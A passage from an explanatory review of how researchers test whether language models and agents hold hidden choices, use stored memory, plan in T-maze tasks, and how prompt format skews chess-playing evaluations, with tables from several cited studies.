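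A sum near 1 can be misleading if only one range is tested. For numbers from 1 to 10, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085, which is within sampling error of 1. But for numbers from 1 to 3 the sum was 2.18, meaning the model answered "Yes" to almost three quarters of the guesses. The sum was 2.025 for numbers up to 9 and 0.08 for numbers up to 20. A model with a fixed number would score 1 for every range, so the result for 1 to 10 looks like a coincidence.

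A sum of zero is also ambiguous, because the instructions tell the model not to reveal its number, and a model that had one could follow them by denying every guess. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong sum can mean either that the model has no fixed number or that its answers are dishonest. They could have checked for dishonest answers with a positive control, by writing the number into a private part of the prompt and asking the same ten questions.

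The ten separate rates allow a stricter test than their sum does. The paper gives only one wording for the model's confirmation that it has thought of a number, so the experimenters probably wrote that reply. If so, every conversation was identical up to the question. A model that chose a number from that text would have chosen the same one each time, so it should have said "Yes" in every trial that asked about that number and in none that asked about the other nine. GPT-4o said "Yes" to 7 in 60.5% of trials, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%, so it fails the stricter test even though its rates sum to nearly one.

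At a temperature of 0.1, the same model said "Yes" to 7 in 89.5% of trials and to 6 in 8.5%, for a sum of 0.985. This looks much more like a fixed choice, but lowering the temperature mainly makes the likelier answer to each question more frequent. A model that always picks 7 can also work out the number again from the text each time, without storing it. Whether a permanent favourite counts as a hidden choice depends partly on the definition.

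### 250 questions about one object

In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues asked the model to think of an object and answer questions comparing it with others, such as whether it is heavier than a cat. The questions covered volume, length, weight, density and hardness. A trial ended after 250 questions, or earlier if the model contradicted itself. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 trials, after about 41 questions on average. GPT-4o did better, and they also tested it with extra information.

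| Information given to GPT-4o | Trials without a contradiction |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5% |
| Rankings of objects on the five properties | 3.0% |
| The object, named again at every question | 21.0% |
| Both | 27.5% |

Missing hidden memory cannot explain most of GPT-4o's failures. When the model was told the object at every question, it had nothing hidden to remember, but it still contradicted itself in 79% of trials. When it was also given the rankings, failures fell only from 173 to 145 out of 200. Huang and colleagues interpret the improvement in the last row differently, as confirmation that the main difficulty is keeping a hidden object fixed.

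Counting failed trials may understate the benefit, because a single slip in 250 questions fails the whole trial. If the risk of a slip is the same at every question, a 13.5% pass rate corresponds to a risk of about 0.80% per question, and a 27.5% pass rate to about 0.52%. On that assumption, the extra information reduced the risk per question by about a third.

Uncertain judgements probably account for some of the rest. The published rankings list each object under only one of the five properties. An elephant ranks near the top for weight, for example, but the rankings don't show whether it is harder than a rubber eraser. Even with the object fixed, a model's answers to such questions might vary from one occasion to the next, as a person's might. The growing list of earlier questions may also interfere, as similar text did in the tests of long contexts. Asking each comparison in a fresh conversation,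 with the object named, would separate these explanations, because the list could not cause any conflicts that remained.

The game also can't establish that a model has a hidden object, because a model without one can pass by checking its earlier answers. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) make this point about number guessing in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* and print a conversation in which Gemini 3 Fast contradicts itself. The model indicated that its number was lower than 60, then lower than 41, then higher than 70. All the guesses and answers were in the conversation, so a player with no number could have avoided the contradiction.

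### Holding a value and changing it

A third experiment by Huang and colleagues is based on a magic trick. The model thinks of four numbers, repeats the list, moves parts of it around, sets one number aside and discards others until one remains. The remaining number always equals the one set aside. Suppose the model thinks of 2, 7, 4, 1 and repeats the list to get 2, 7, 4, 1, 2, 7, 4, 1. Moving the first three numbers into the middle leaves a 1 at each end. The model sets aside the 1 at the front, and the remaining steps discard everything except the 1 at the back.

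Among the models that answered without reasoning, Llama-3.1-405B did best, with matching numbers in 26% of trials. Most of the others scored below 6%. Reasoning models ranged from 36% for o4-mini to 100% for DeepSeek-R1. Huang and colleagues call the reasoning a bypass because the model can write the numbers down in it.

The scores don't distinguish between holding a value and calculating with it. All the instructions stay in the conversation, so a reasoning model can wait until the end to pick four numbers and work through the trick. A model that doesn't reason may fail because it can't carry out the steps in its activations, even if it could have kept the original four numbers. A few of the matches may also come from naming a favourite number twice. About two thirds of o4-mini's correct answers were 7.

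Mozer and colleagues explain why the trick should be much harder than remembering one number. Information in a transformer passes upwards through the layers, so if a model chooses a number at layer 40 while processing one token, it can use that number at later tokens only from layer 41 upwards. This matters little for a number that never changes. In the trick, however, each new list depends on the previous one, so each step can push the result into a higher layer until none are left. Some sequences of steps have shortcuts that avoid this, but the model has to learn them during training.

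### Forking a game of Hangman

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, combined the reveal with direct questions. The model hosts the game, and a simple program guesses letters. After four turns, the experimenters make six copies of the conversation. In one copy, they ask for the word. In each of the other five, they ask whether the word is a different candidate. All five candidates fit the game so far, and one is the word from the reveal. The model passes if it says "yes" to that word and "no" to the other four. It fails if it has already given the word away.

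In a second task, the model plays a patient with a hidden illness while the program asks about symptoms. Plain models lost their reasoning after each turn. In the "private notes" version, a separate step rewrote a short block of notes after each reply, and the model could read them at its next turn. The table shows the percentage of 50 runs that passed.

| Task and version | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
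|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, plain | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Hangman, all reasoning kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Hangman, private notes | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Diagnosis, plain | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Diagnosis, all reasoning kept | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Diagnosis, private notes | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

A player that hasn't chosen a word can pass by luck. If it says "yes" to each candidate with probability p, independently of the reveal, it passes with probability p(1 − p)⁴, which peaks at about 8% when p = 0.2. With only 50 runs, the plain models' Hangman scores are consistent with such guessing. The 26% in the diagnosis task is higher, perhaps because the model kept choosing the same illness. The larger GPT-OSS model had a strong tendency to choose sarcoidosis.

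The versions with notes are the positive control that the number-guessing test lacked. The same models answered the same questions consistently once the secret was stored somewhere, so the questions can detect a fixed choice. The notes usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of what the retained reasoning took.

Some failures have causes other than forgetting. Qwen3 32B often revealed the illness during the conversation, which probably explains why even private notes raised its score only to 18%. GPT-OSS 20B typically denied all five candidates, including the secret it had named in the other copy. Denying every candidate would produce a sum of zero in the number-guessing game.

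The results with the larger GPT-OSS model hardly depended on when the experimenters copied the conversation. With copies made after two, four, six or eight turns, the plain model passed 8% to 18% of the time and the version with notes 96% to 98%. The version that kept its reasoning passed 94% to 100% of the time in these runs, compared with 82% in the main experiment. Differences of about ten points between scores in the table may therefore be due to chance.

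Baldelli and colleagues also give a proof that a model which sees only the public conversation cannot leave more than one secret word possible and still always answer consistently with the secret. Suppose that "planet" and "jungle" both fit the game so far, and the player asks about the letter J. The right answer is no if the secret is "planet" and yes if it is "jungle". The model sees the same conversation in both cases, so it has the same probability of saying yes in each and can't always be right in both.

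The proof assumes that either word could be the secret. A model that always uses "planet" could work out every answer from the conversation and that one word. It would never contradict itself, and a player who didn't know about the habit could not tell what the word was. This satisfies the paper's definitions, so the theorem is too strong as stated. The argument does show that a model that works out its answers from the conversation cannot vary its secret between games that look the same from outside. The models have favourite words ("planet" for the larger GPT-OSS model, "python" for the smaller), but in the plain version they evidently did not use them consistently enough to pass.

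### When the reasoning stays in the conversation

Shanahan and colleagues noted in 2023 that a chatbot could overcome the problem by recording the object it chose in a monologue hidden from the user. A hidden chain of thought is such a monologue, but it helps only if the software includes it in the model's input at the next turn.

Two conversations with Gemini 3 illustrate the problem. In an informal trial in November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues saw from a summary of the model's reasoning that it had chosen "GALAXY". When they asked whether the word contained an A, the model referred to the word as "JUNGLE" in its reasoning and answered no. Mozer and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Thinking chose 42, correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60, and then answered "lower" to a guess of 42.

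Mozer and colleagues say the number was still in the model's input but the model failed to use it. Baldelli and colleagues say standard chat interfaces discard reasoning between turns. In both games, the second answer fits everything the user could see, as we would expect if the model had lost its earlier reasoning. But a model that still had its earlier reasoning and ignored it could answer the same way, so the transcripts can't settle the disagreement.

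AI companies have also changed how much earlier reasoning they keep. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* described a system that removed earlier reasoning, so the model did not see it in later turns. With newer Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, each reply includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The developer's program sends this copy back with the next message, and Anthropic's server decrypts it and rebuilds the reasoning for the model. The user sees a summary at most. Developers can't turn reasoning off in several models, including Claude Opus 5.5.

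A model of this kind can choose a word in its reasoning on the first turn and look it up later. If it then plays perfectly, the test has measured whether it can find a word in its context, which is much easier than keeping the word only in its activations. The model can still play a fair game of Hangman this way, but unless the reasoning is removed, its success doesn't show what it can represent without writing.

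The same arrangement can make a test fail for the wrong reason. If the experimenters write the model's confirmation themselves, as Huang and colleagues seem to have done, the model has no turn in which to reason and choose. Editing an earlier message causes a similar problem. According to Anthropic, adding messages to the end of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 leaves the earlier reasoning usable, but changing an earlier message either produces an error or removes the reasoning that came after it, although some older accounts are exempt by default. Experimenters can therefore safely fork a conversation by adding different final questions, but changing earlier messages could delete the secret they are testing for.

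How much a model is hurt by losing its earlier reasoning depends on whether it can reconstruct the contents. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, gave agents a filing task and sent them messages when a file's lock changed, without saying whether it was now open or closed. All the messages stayed in the prompt. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rules in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file. When it reasoned before each command, the rate was at most 2.3%, whether or not the software kept the earlier reasoning. The agent could work out the state of the locks again from the messages. Keeping the reasoning made such a large difference in Hangman because the host can't work out its word again from the letters guessed so far.

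Researchers do not appear to have published a controlled test of hidden choices on any model released in 2026. The newest model Huang and colleagues tested dates from April 2025, and the Gemini 3 results come from single conversations. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* nevertheless says that recent work "confirms" that frontier models fail to maintain latent state. The existing experiments support only the narrower conclusion that several models from 2024 and 2025 did not answer as if they had settled on a secret when no text recorded one.

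An experimenter could let a current model write its own confirmation, then fork the conversation and ask about each candidate number in a separate copy. The experimenter would do this once with the earlier reasoning intact and once with all of it removed, which Anthropic's rules allow. If the answers agree on one number only when the reasoning is present, the model was reading the number from its reasoning. If they agree in both conditions, the model may default to the same number every time, which the experimenter could check by repeating the test across many differently worded conversations. With an open model, the experimenter could also replace the activations at the confirmation with those from a conversation in which the answers fit another number. If the answers switched to that number, those activations would have contained the model's choice.

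## What agents store and whether they use it

In the Hangman experiments, models that kept a short block of private notes could remember a secret word that they otherwise lost. Agents on long jobs also use notes to carry facts from one session to the next. A note helps only if the agent writes it, keeps it accurate, finds it again and acts on it. A failure at any of these steps can produce the same wrong action.

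Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes the process as a loop. Slightly simplified, it is

action = π(input, R(M, input), goals)

new M = U(M, input, action, feedback)

where M is the store of notes, R retrieves from it, U writes and revises it, and π is the model that chooses the action.

Suppose the courier's customer says on Monday that she accepts parcels only with a signature. On Thursday the dispatcher, which no longer has Monday's transcript, tells the courier to leave her parcel on the doorstep. The table shows how an experimenter could find which step failed.

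| Step | Possible fault | Perturbation | Result that points to this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | The agent never noted the remark | Supply a correct note in the store | The agent now asks for a signature |
| Keeping accurate | A revision changed "only" to "preferably" | Corrupt a correct note in the same way | The agent makes the same mistake |
| Retrieving | The note is in the store, but the search misses it | Supply the note directly in the prompt | The agent now asks for a signature |
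| Acting | The note is in the prompt but has no effect | Delete it, or swap it for an equally long irrelevant note | The agent behaves as before |

A good first test is to supply the note directly in the prompt. If the agent still leaves the parcel on the doorstep, it is failing to act on the note. If it asks for a signature, one of the earlier steps failed. As in the tests on long texts, the swap is a better test than deletion, and it also controls for any effect of simply having a note there.

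### The right value in the prompt

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested agents in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In one session, a user states a fact, such as an agreed refund, and tells the agent not to act on it yet. A later session requires the fact but does not repeat it. In the hardest tasks, the user revises the fact in between, so only the latest value is right. An automated check confirmed that agents had no other way to get the answer in the later session, and in the pilot, agents without memory failed every such task.

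The pilot covered 9,940 sessions with GPT-4.1 mini, run once with simple memory software and once with better versions. One better version searched old records for passages similar in meaning to the current request. On the hardest tasks, this search put the latest value in the prompt in 55 sessions, and the agent acted on it in 30, so the ignore rate was 25/55, or 0.45. With so few sessions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.32 to 0.59, and it would be wider if it accounted for sessions that share a storyline.

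The true rate is probably lower than 0.45. A program counted a value as used if it appeared in the agent's commands. A person who labelled 100 sessions without seeing the program's results agreed with them on 93. In the other seven, the program had missed a use, typically because the agent had reformatted the value.

"Ignoring" is also a misleading word for some of these failures, because an agent that pays out the old refund has used its memory. The search often returned the old and new values together, with nothing to show which was newer. The same model succeeded on 95% to 100% of these tasks when it received the complete transcripts in order, although these also contained the old values. The order of events probably helped it choose the new ones. Adding dates to the retrieved records while changing nothing else would test this.

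Memory that overwrites old values avoids the conflict. On the pilot's hardest tasks, agents using the search succeeded 35% to 70% of the time, depending on the domain. They succeeded 70% to 100% of the time with a summary that a model rewrote after each session, and 75% to 100% with a store that kept one current value per fact. A further 13,500 sessions with three models gave a similar ranking. Results with the search were also the least predictable. In customer support, agents using it succeeded 45%, 90% and 75% of the time in three repetitions with the same model and newly generated tasks.

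Mishra and Mishra also corrupted the memory by adding outdated records at a rate of 30%. Success in customer support fell by 25 percentage points for a hybrid of the fact store and the search. It fell by 20 points for the fact store alone, but this drop was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The study is too small to rule out that outdated records harm both about equally.

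An agent can also remember a value and decide not to use it. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded only 75% of the time with complete transcripts, while the three main models always succeeded. It quoted the revised refund but then asked for a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the new amount was the user's statement. This result comes from only 50 sessions in one domain, but it is a good reason to compare each model's score with its own full-transcript score before attributing failures to memory.

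### Answering questions and doing tasks

Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) found in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* that most failures occurred one step earlier, at retrieval. They tested every combination of three ways of writing notes and three ways of searching them. Average accuracy on questions about long conversations ranged from 57.1% to 77.2% across search methods, but varied by only 3 to 8 percentage points across writing methods. Storing raw pieces of the conversation worked at least as well as extracting facts or summarising.

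The agent's task differs between the two studies. An agent answering a question about a conversation, like one asked to find a planted sentence, can tell from the request what to look for. To issue a refund, an agent has to realise that an old agreement applies, choose between two amounts and put the right one into a command.

*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) compares recall and task performance in one benchmark for personal assistants. When the experimenters supplied exactly the notes that a task required, agents answered nearly all questions about those notes correctly but still made errors on tasks that involved using tools or producing documents. Agents did better on those tasks when the experimenters also specified which tools to use, in what order, and where to find the values. A good score on questions about stored facts is therefore weak evidence that an agent will act on them.

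### Deleting a note or replacing its content

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn from experience by storing full transcripts of earlier successes and short lessons that a model distils from earlier attempts. To test whether the agents used these records, they emptied the transcripts, shuffled them, or replaced them with transcripts of unrelated tasks. They also corrupted the lessons or replaced them with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols. The tests covered four agent designs, 13 models and nine environments.

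Changing the transcripts usually lowered success substantially, while changing the lessons usually made little difference. The agents may not have needed the lessons because they also had the transcripts. To check this, Zhao and colleagues tested an agent design that stores only lessons. Deleting the lessons lowered success on all four sets of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant lessons, or even rows of symbols, left success almost unchanged or slightly higher, so the benefit came mostly from having some text in that place.

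These experiments measured success rather than individual actions, so they could miss a lesson that changed how an agent reached the same goal. Some lessons were also too vague to change anything. An agent that already tends to check its work will do so with or without the note "check your work". A stricter test would use a lesson with an unusual instruction, such as searching the second page of results first, and look for that action.

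### Notes that get worse with each revision

Many agents revise their notes after every task, and each revision can introduce errors. Du calls the gradual loss of detail "summarization drift" and gives the example of a rare but critical instruction that disappears after three rounds of summarising.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of revising notes by keeping the underlying experience fixed. The researchers used 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which a solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without notes. The researchers then had it write lessons from the correct solutions to these puzzles. In one condition it processed all the solutions together, and in the other it revised its notes after each puzzle.

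GPT-5.4 still solved every puzzle after 10 and 50 rounds when using notes from all the solutions together, but it solved 10 of 19 by the tenth round when using notes revised one puzzle at a time. Both conditions used the same correct solutions, so their quality can't explain the difference. The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate on these puzzles, but the main text gives it as the accuracy.

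A larger test covered 33 puzzles that the model could solve without notes, with ten runs each. Average accuracy was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% with notes after one round of revision and 38.5% after ten. Without notes the model solved every puzzle at least once, but with notes it never solved 11 of them after one round or 13 after ten. Part of this loss may come from selection, since puzzles chosen because the model solved them will tend to look harder on a second attempt. Selection can't explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%, because the model had notes in both cases.

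Newer models show a similar pattern when they manage their own notes over 400 steps.

| Model | Accuracy without notes | Best accuracy with notes | Accuracy at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The best accuracy is the highest of several measurements, so some decline from it would occur by chance. Comparing with the score without notes avoids this problem. By that comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 still gained 8 points, GLM 5.2 gained nothing, and the other two lost 10.

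An agent that kept the original records and wrote no lessons did about as well as agents free to choose what to keep, and about twice as well as agents forced to turn every record into a lesson. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend such an agent as a control. If it beats an agent with revised notes, the revisions are hurting that agent's performance. The control becomes impractical on very long jobs, where the original records no longer fit in the context window.

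### What one note contributes

Experimenters can also measure the effect of a single note. Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, has a model answer a question with no notes, with one note, and with an altered version of that note. If s is the score of the answer, then

utility = s(with note) − s(no notes)

stability = s(with note) − s(altered note)

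The method keeps a note if its utility is positive and its stability is not negative. On 87 questions about long conversations, notes that supported the right answer had an average utility of +0.307. Irrelevant notes averaged −0.009 and deliberately misleading ones −0.033. Utility therefore separated supporting notes from the other two kinds, but hardly separated irrelevant notes from misleading ones.

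Answers based on the selected notes scored 0.846 out of 1, compared with 0.839 for a search by similarity, 0.515 for the full conversation history and 0.429 for no notes. The lead over the search is tiny, and the selection used labels that marked notes as useful, irrelevant or harmful, along with a scorer that had access to the expected answer. A working agent would have neither. The method is more convincing as a way to measure notes than as a way to choose them.

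"Stability" is also an odd name for the second quantity, because a large positive value means that altering the note lowered the score, so the answer depended on the details that changed. The average for useful notes was only +0.027. Either the alterations usually left the important details intact, or the answers didn't depend on them.

Testing each note on its own can miss notes that matter only in combination. Suppose one note gives the customer's address as Mill Lane and another records that Mill Lane is closed to vans. Neither note alone would change which vehicle the dispatcher chooses, so both would have a utility of zero. Deleting either one from the full set would reveal that both matter. But deletion misses facts that are stored twice, so an experimenter needs both designs.

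Each measurement also needs a noise floor. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) count separately the tasks that an agent solves only with memory and those that it solves only without:

gain = P(success with memory | failure without)

regression = P(failure with memory | success without)

An agent rerun without memory failed 9.7% of the tasks it had solved before. This regression rate was only 6.5% when the agent had a list of short lessons, so the lessons prevented more failures than they caused. Linking each lesson to the transcript it came from, so that the agent could check the lesson, lowered the rate to 4.5%.

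Some notes still did harm. Lee and colleagues collected 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task it had solved in all three runs without memory. A language model compared the transcripts and attributed 184 of the failures, or 52%, to a note that the agent had followed. In 70 of these, the note was wrong. In most of the others, the note was right but the agent misunderstood it or applied it to the wrong situation. These attributions rest on a model's reading of the transcripts, and could be tested by deleting the suspect note and running the task again several times.

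### A cue, a corridor and a turn

A failure to act on stored information can also be a failure to plan. If the dispatcher retrieves the note about signatures and ignores it, the agent may not have predicted that an unsigned parcel will come back the next day.

Researchers have long used a T-shaped maze to study this kind of task. An agent sees a cue at the start, such as a green light that means "left", then walks down a corridor and turns left or right at the end. The correct turn leads to a reward, which may come later. To succeed, the agent has to remember the cue until it reaches the junction and choose its turn for the sake of that reward.

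Experimenters can vary the two demands separately. The length of the corridor sets the distance from cue to decision, and the length of a passage without choices after the junction sets the delay from decision to reward. The table compares an agent that forgets the cue after 20 steps with one that remembers everything but counts only the next five rewards. "Chance" means that the agent turns correctly half the time.

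| Steps from cue to turn | Steps from turn to reward | Extra help | Memory failure predicts | Planning failure predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | None | Correct | Correct |
| 100 | 1 | None | Chance | Correct |
| 5 | 50 | None | Correct | Chance |
| 100 | 50 | None | Chance | Chance |
| 100 | 1 | Cue stays visible | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | 50 | Small reward for the right turn | Correct | Correct |

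We can't tell the two agents apart using the maze with both distances long. The visible cue removes the need for memory, and *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) includes such a version as a control. The small reward removes the need to look ahead. Every maze also has to reward progress along the corridor, since an agent that counts only five rewards would otherwise gain nothing by walking down it.

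Some versions hide the cue in a side room, which the agent has to visit first. An agent that skips the room may plan well but have poor memory. In *More Than Irrational*, a 2025 study of simulated agents, agents with perfect memory looked at the cue once and went to the correct exit. Those with a 40% chance of losing the memory learned to look for longer, and those with a 70% chance learned to go back and check. Agents with no memory learned to skip the room and guess, since they would have forgotten the cue before they could use it. To distinguish poor memory from poor planning, testers can keep the cue visible after the agent has found it. An agent that skipped the room because of poor memory should then learn to visit it.

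### Memory length and credit-assignment length

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, define the two demands formally. The memory length of a policy is the smallest n for which its choice of action depends only on the last n observations and actions:

P(aₜ | whole history) = P(aₜ | last n steps)

Credit assignment means working out which actions deserve credit for a reward. Let Gₙ(h, a) be the expected sum of the next n rewards if the agent takes action a after history h and then follows its policy. The credit-assignment length at h is the smallest n for which the best action a* has already overtaken every worse action a′:

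Gₙ(h, a*) > Gₙ(h, a′)

A policy's length is the largest value over all the situations that arise under the policy. A task's length is the smallest length among its optimal policies.

In the earlier three-door example, door C overtakes the other two only at the third step, so the credit-assignment length at the start is three. If the doors and rewards are all in view, the memory length is only one.

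Ni and colleagues built two T-mazes that last T steps. In the passive maze, the agent starts at the cue and gets an immediate small penalty whenever it falls behind on its way to the junction, so the credit-assignment length is 1 and the memory length is T. In the active maze, the cue is one step to the left of the start, away from the junction. Stepping left brings no reward until the last turn, so both lengths are T.

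Ni and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents with either a transformer or an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The transformers solved passive mazes of up to 1,500 steps, while the LSTMs began to fail at 250. In the active maze, both failed at 250 steps. The transformers still reached the junction, and they had enough memory for that distance, since they had solved much longer passive mazes. Ni and colleagues conclude that credit assignment was the obstacle.

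The active maze is also harder because visiting the cue brings no benefit until the agent has learned what the cue means, and the agent can't learn that without visiting it. Training an agent on the passive maze first and then moving the cue one step away would show how much of the failure comes from having to learn to visit the cue and what it means at the same time.

Many tests designed for either memory or credit assignment require both. Ni and colleagues list several earlier T-mazes in which the memory length and the credit-assignment length both equal the length of the task. The T-maze in *ELMUR* (2025), a study of agents with added memory, gives a reward only at the correct goal. By Ni and colleagues' definition, this makes the credit-assignment length long too, so an agent could fail the test even if its memory works.

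### Mazes that a short memory can pass

Success can be misleading too. In *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024) compare the distance from an event to the decision that depends on it, ξ, with the number of past steps that the agent can read directly, K. If ξ is no larger than K, the agent can simply look at the event again. A test of long-term memory therefore requires

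K < ξ for every event that the agent has to remember

In one experiment, an agent sees an object at the start of a maze and later has to choose the matching one. When the distance between the object and the choice was fixed at 22 steps, the agent succeeded if it could read 22 steps back and failed if it could read only 14. When the distance varied between 7 and 22 steps, it did well with either limit, so testing on the variable maze alone would not have revealed that the agent had no long-term memory.

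For example, if all distances from 7 to 22 are equally likely, half of them fit within a 14-step window. An agent that succeeds on those and guesses on the rest will be right 75% of the time. Separate scores for each distance would reveal the problem that the average hides.

*Decision Titan* (2026) satisfies the rule by the smallest possible margin. The distance in its T-maze is six steps, and its agents can read five. An ordinary transformer failed, while one with an added memory succeeded. This is good evidence that the added memory works, but it doesn't show how far back that memory reaches.

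The rule also doesn't separate memory from planning. Cherepanov and colleagues deliberately treat memory and credit assignment as one ability to connect distant events, so a maze can meet their condition even if its reward comes late. A test of memory alone has to meet their condition and also keep the credit-assignment length short.

### Replacing an old cue

In the mazes so far, the agent has to remember one cue. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether agents can replace a remembered cue with a new one. Its Endless T-Maze joins several corridors, each with a new cue that makes the previous one obsolete. *ALER* (2026) reports later results with corridors of two to five steps. The table shows success rates for an LSTM, a transformer with added memory (GTrXL) and another memory network (FFM).

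| Number of corridors | LSTM | GTrXL | FFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 47% | 92% |
| 3 | 100% | 15% | 43% |
| 5 | 100% | 4% | 3% |

More corridors also give an agent more chances to make a mistake. If an agent gets each turn right with probability p, it will complete n corridors with probability pⁿ. For GTrXL, this predicts about 10% for three corridors (0.47³) and 2% for five (0.47⁵), close to the scores in the table. GTrXL did no better than guessing even with one cue, so its decline is not evidence that it has trouble replacing cues. For FFM, the same calculation predicts 78% and 66%, but it scored only 43% and 3%.

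FFM could therefore usually keep one cue but failed when it had to replace cues repeatedly, even though no corridor was longer than five steps. Its score with three corridors varied widely between training runs, and longer mazes may be harder to learn for other reasons. One control would keep all the corridors but show the same cue in each. If FFM then succeeded, it probably failed before because it had trouble replacing the old cue, much like the agents that retrieved two refund amounts and paid the wrong one.

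## How prompts, formats and scoring mislead

Unlike the maze agents, which had trained on the kind of maze they faced, a language model often encounters a test for the first time in the prompt. It may fail because it misinterprets the instructions, because the format doesn't suit it, or because the scoring program rejects a valid answer. It may also pass without planning or remembering anything, by repeating a solution from its training text or by following hints in the prompt.

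### Chess with and without the full record

Early versions of ChatGPT confidently made illegal chess moves, and many people concluded that it couldn't play. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes games against ChatGPT-3.5 under two kinds of prompt. In one game where the user and the model simply exchanged moves in conversation, the model could not produce a legal move by move 8. In another, it broke down by move 14. The other prompt told the model that it was a grandmaster, asked for its next move without commentary, and supplied the complete record of the game in every message. ChatGPT-3.5 then usually played legally for 20 to 30 moves, at an estimated 1000 Elo. (Elo is the usual rating for chess players. A player 400 points above another should score about 91% against them.)

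According to the post, the full record may have helped because it resembles the game records in the training text. But the second prompt also added the grandmaster role and the ban on commentary, and the post covers only a handful of games. An experimenter would have to change the role, the ban and the record one at a time to find out which mattered.

According to a later correction to the post, another OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, plays legal moves at around 1800 to 2000 Elo when prompted correctly. This model continues a text instead of holding a conversation. *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) summarises experiments in which the blogger Dynomight got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play almost as well. The two most effective changes were adding three worked examples and having GPT-4o repeat all the earlier moves before choosing its next move. The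 earlier moves were already in the prompt, so repeating them gave the model no new information about the game.

Evaluators sometimes fine-tune a model on a task to find the limit of its ability, but in chess this did not remove the effect of format. Experimenters fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT-3.5, on game records written either as one block of moves or as alternating user and assistant messages. Before fine-tuning, the model's rate of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to 25% across prompts that almost always produced something in chess notation. Fine-tuning largely removed the differences due to wording, but models trained on alternating messages still made more illegal moves than those trained on single blocks. The best score after fine-tuning in one format therefore does not set an upper limit on the score in another.

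A model may also play badly because it is continuing the record of a bad game. A commenter on the chess post beat gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in nine moves by moving the white king up the board. The model did the same with its own king and was checkmated. That game is poor evidence about whether the model can foresee a checkmate, because when one side opens with absurd moves, the record may well continue with absurd replies.

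### Chess through tools

Format still affected reasoning models. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) had more than 50 models play whole games as agents. Before each move, a model could use tools to see the board and list the legal moves, but it did not see the earlier moves. In the first round of games, the opponent moved at random. The table shows two reasoning models' scores over 30 games per setting, with a draw counting as half a win.

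| Setting | o4-mini (low) | Grok 3 Mini (low) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.3% | 61.7% |
| Board and legal moves in the prompt, no tools to fetch them | 96.7% | 71.7% |
| Board in compact chess notation instead of a diagram | 95.0% | 63.3% |
| No list of legal moves | 86.7% | 36.7% |
| Earlier moves added | 76.7% | 75.0% |

Supplying the same information in the prompt instead of through tools raised o4-mini's score by 23 points. An evaluator who saw only the standard setting might have attributed those lost points to weak planning. Taking away the list of legal moves seemed to help o4-mini and hurt Grok 3 Mini, so no single format would have been fair to both. (With 30 games per setting, differences of ten points or so may be chance.)

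Kolasani and colleagues then estimated the strength of the best models by having them play a chess engine set to several levels. The strongest, o3 at its low reasoning setting, was rated 758 Elo. That is more than 1,000 points below the rating for the older gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but this doesn't show that o3 was the weaker player. The older model was given the whole game as one text, whereas o3 had to fetch the board with a tool and wasn't given the earlier moves. The opponents also differed, and the older model's rating is an informal estimate.

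### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

Good play can also mislead. Willison points out that GPT-4's training text included chess games, all by players rated 1800 or higher. A model that answers a common opening correctly may be recalling the usual reply. Another commenter under the chess post found that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played no better than the chat models after an unusual opening.

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested for recall with three sets of 500 positions. Each familiar position had appeared at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The researchers made the near-familiar positions by playing ten random moves for each side from the start and discarding any position found in the database. They made the unfamiliar ones by placing the kings and up to ten other pieces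 per side at random. The table gives the percentage of illegal moves.

| Model | Familiar | Near-familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
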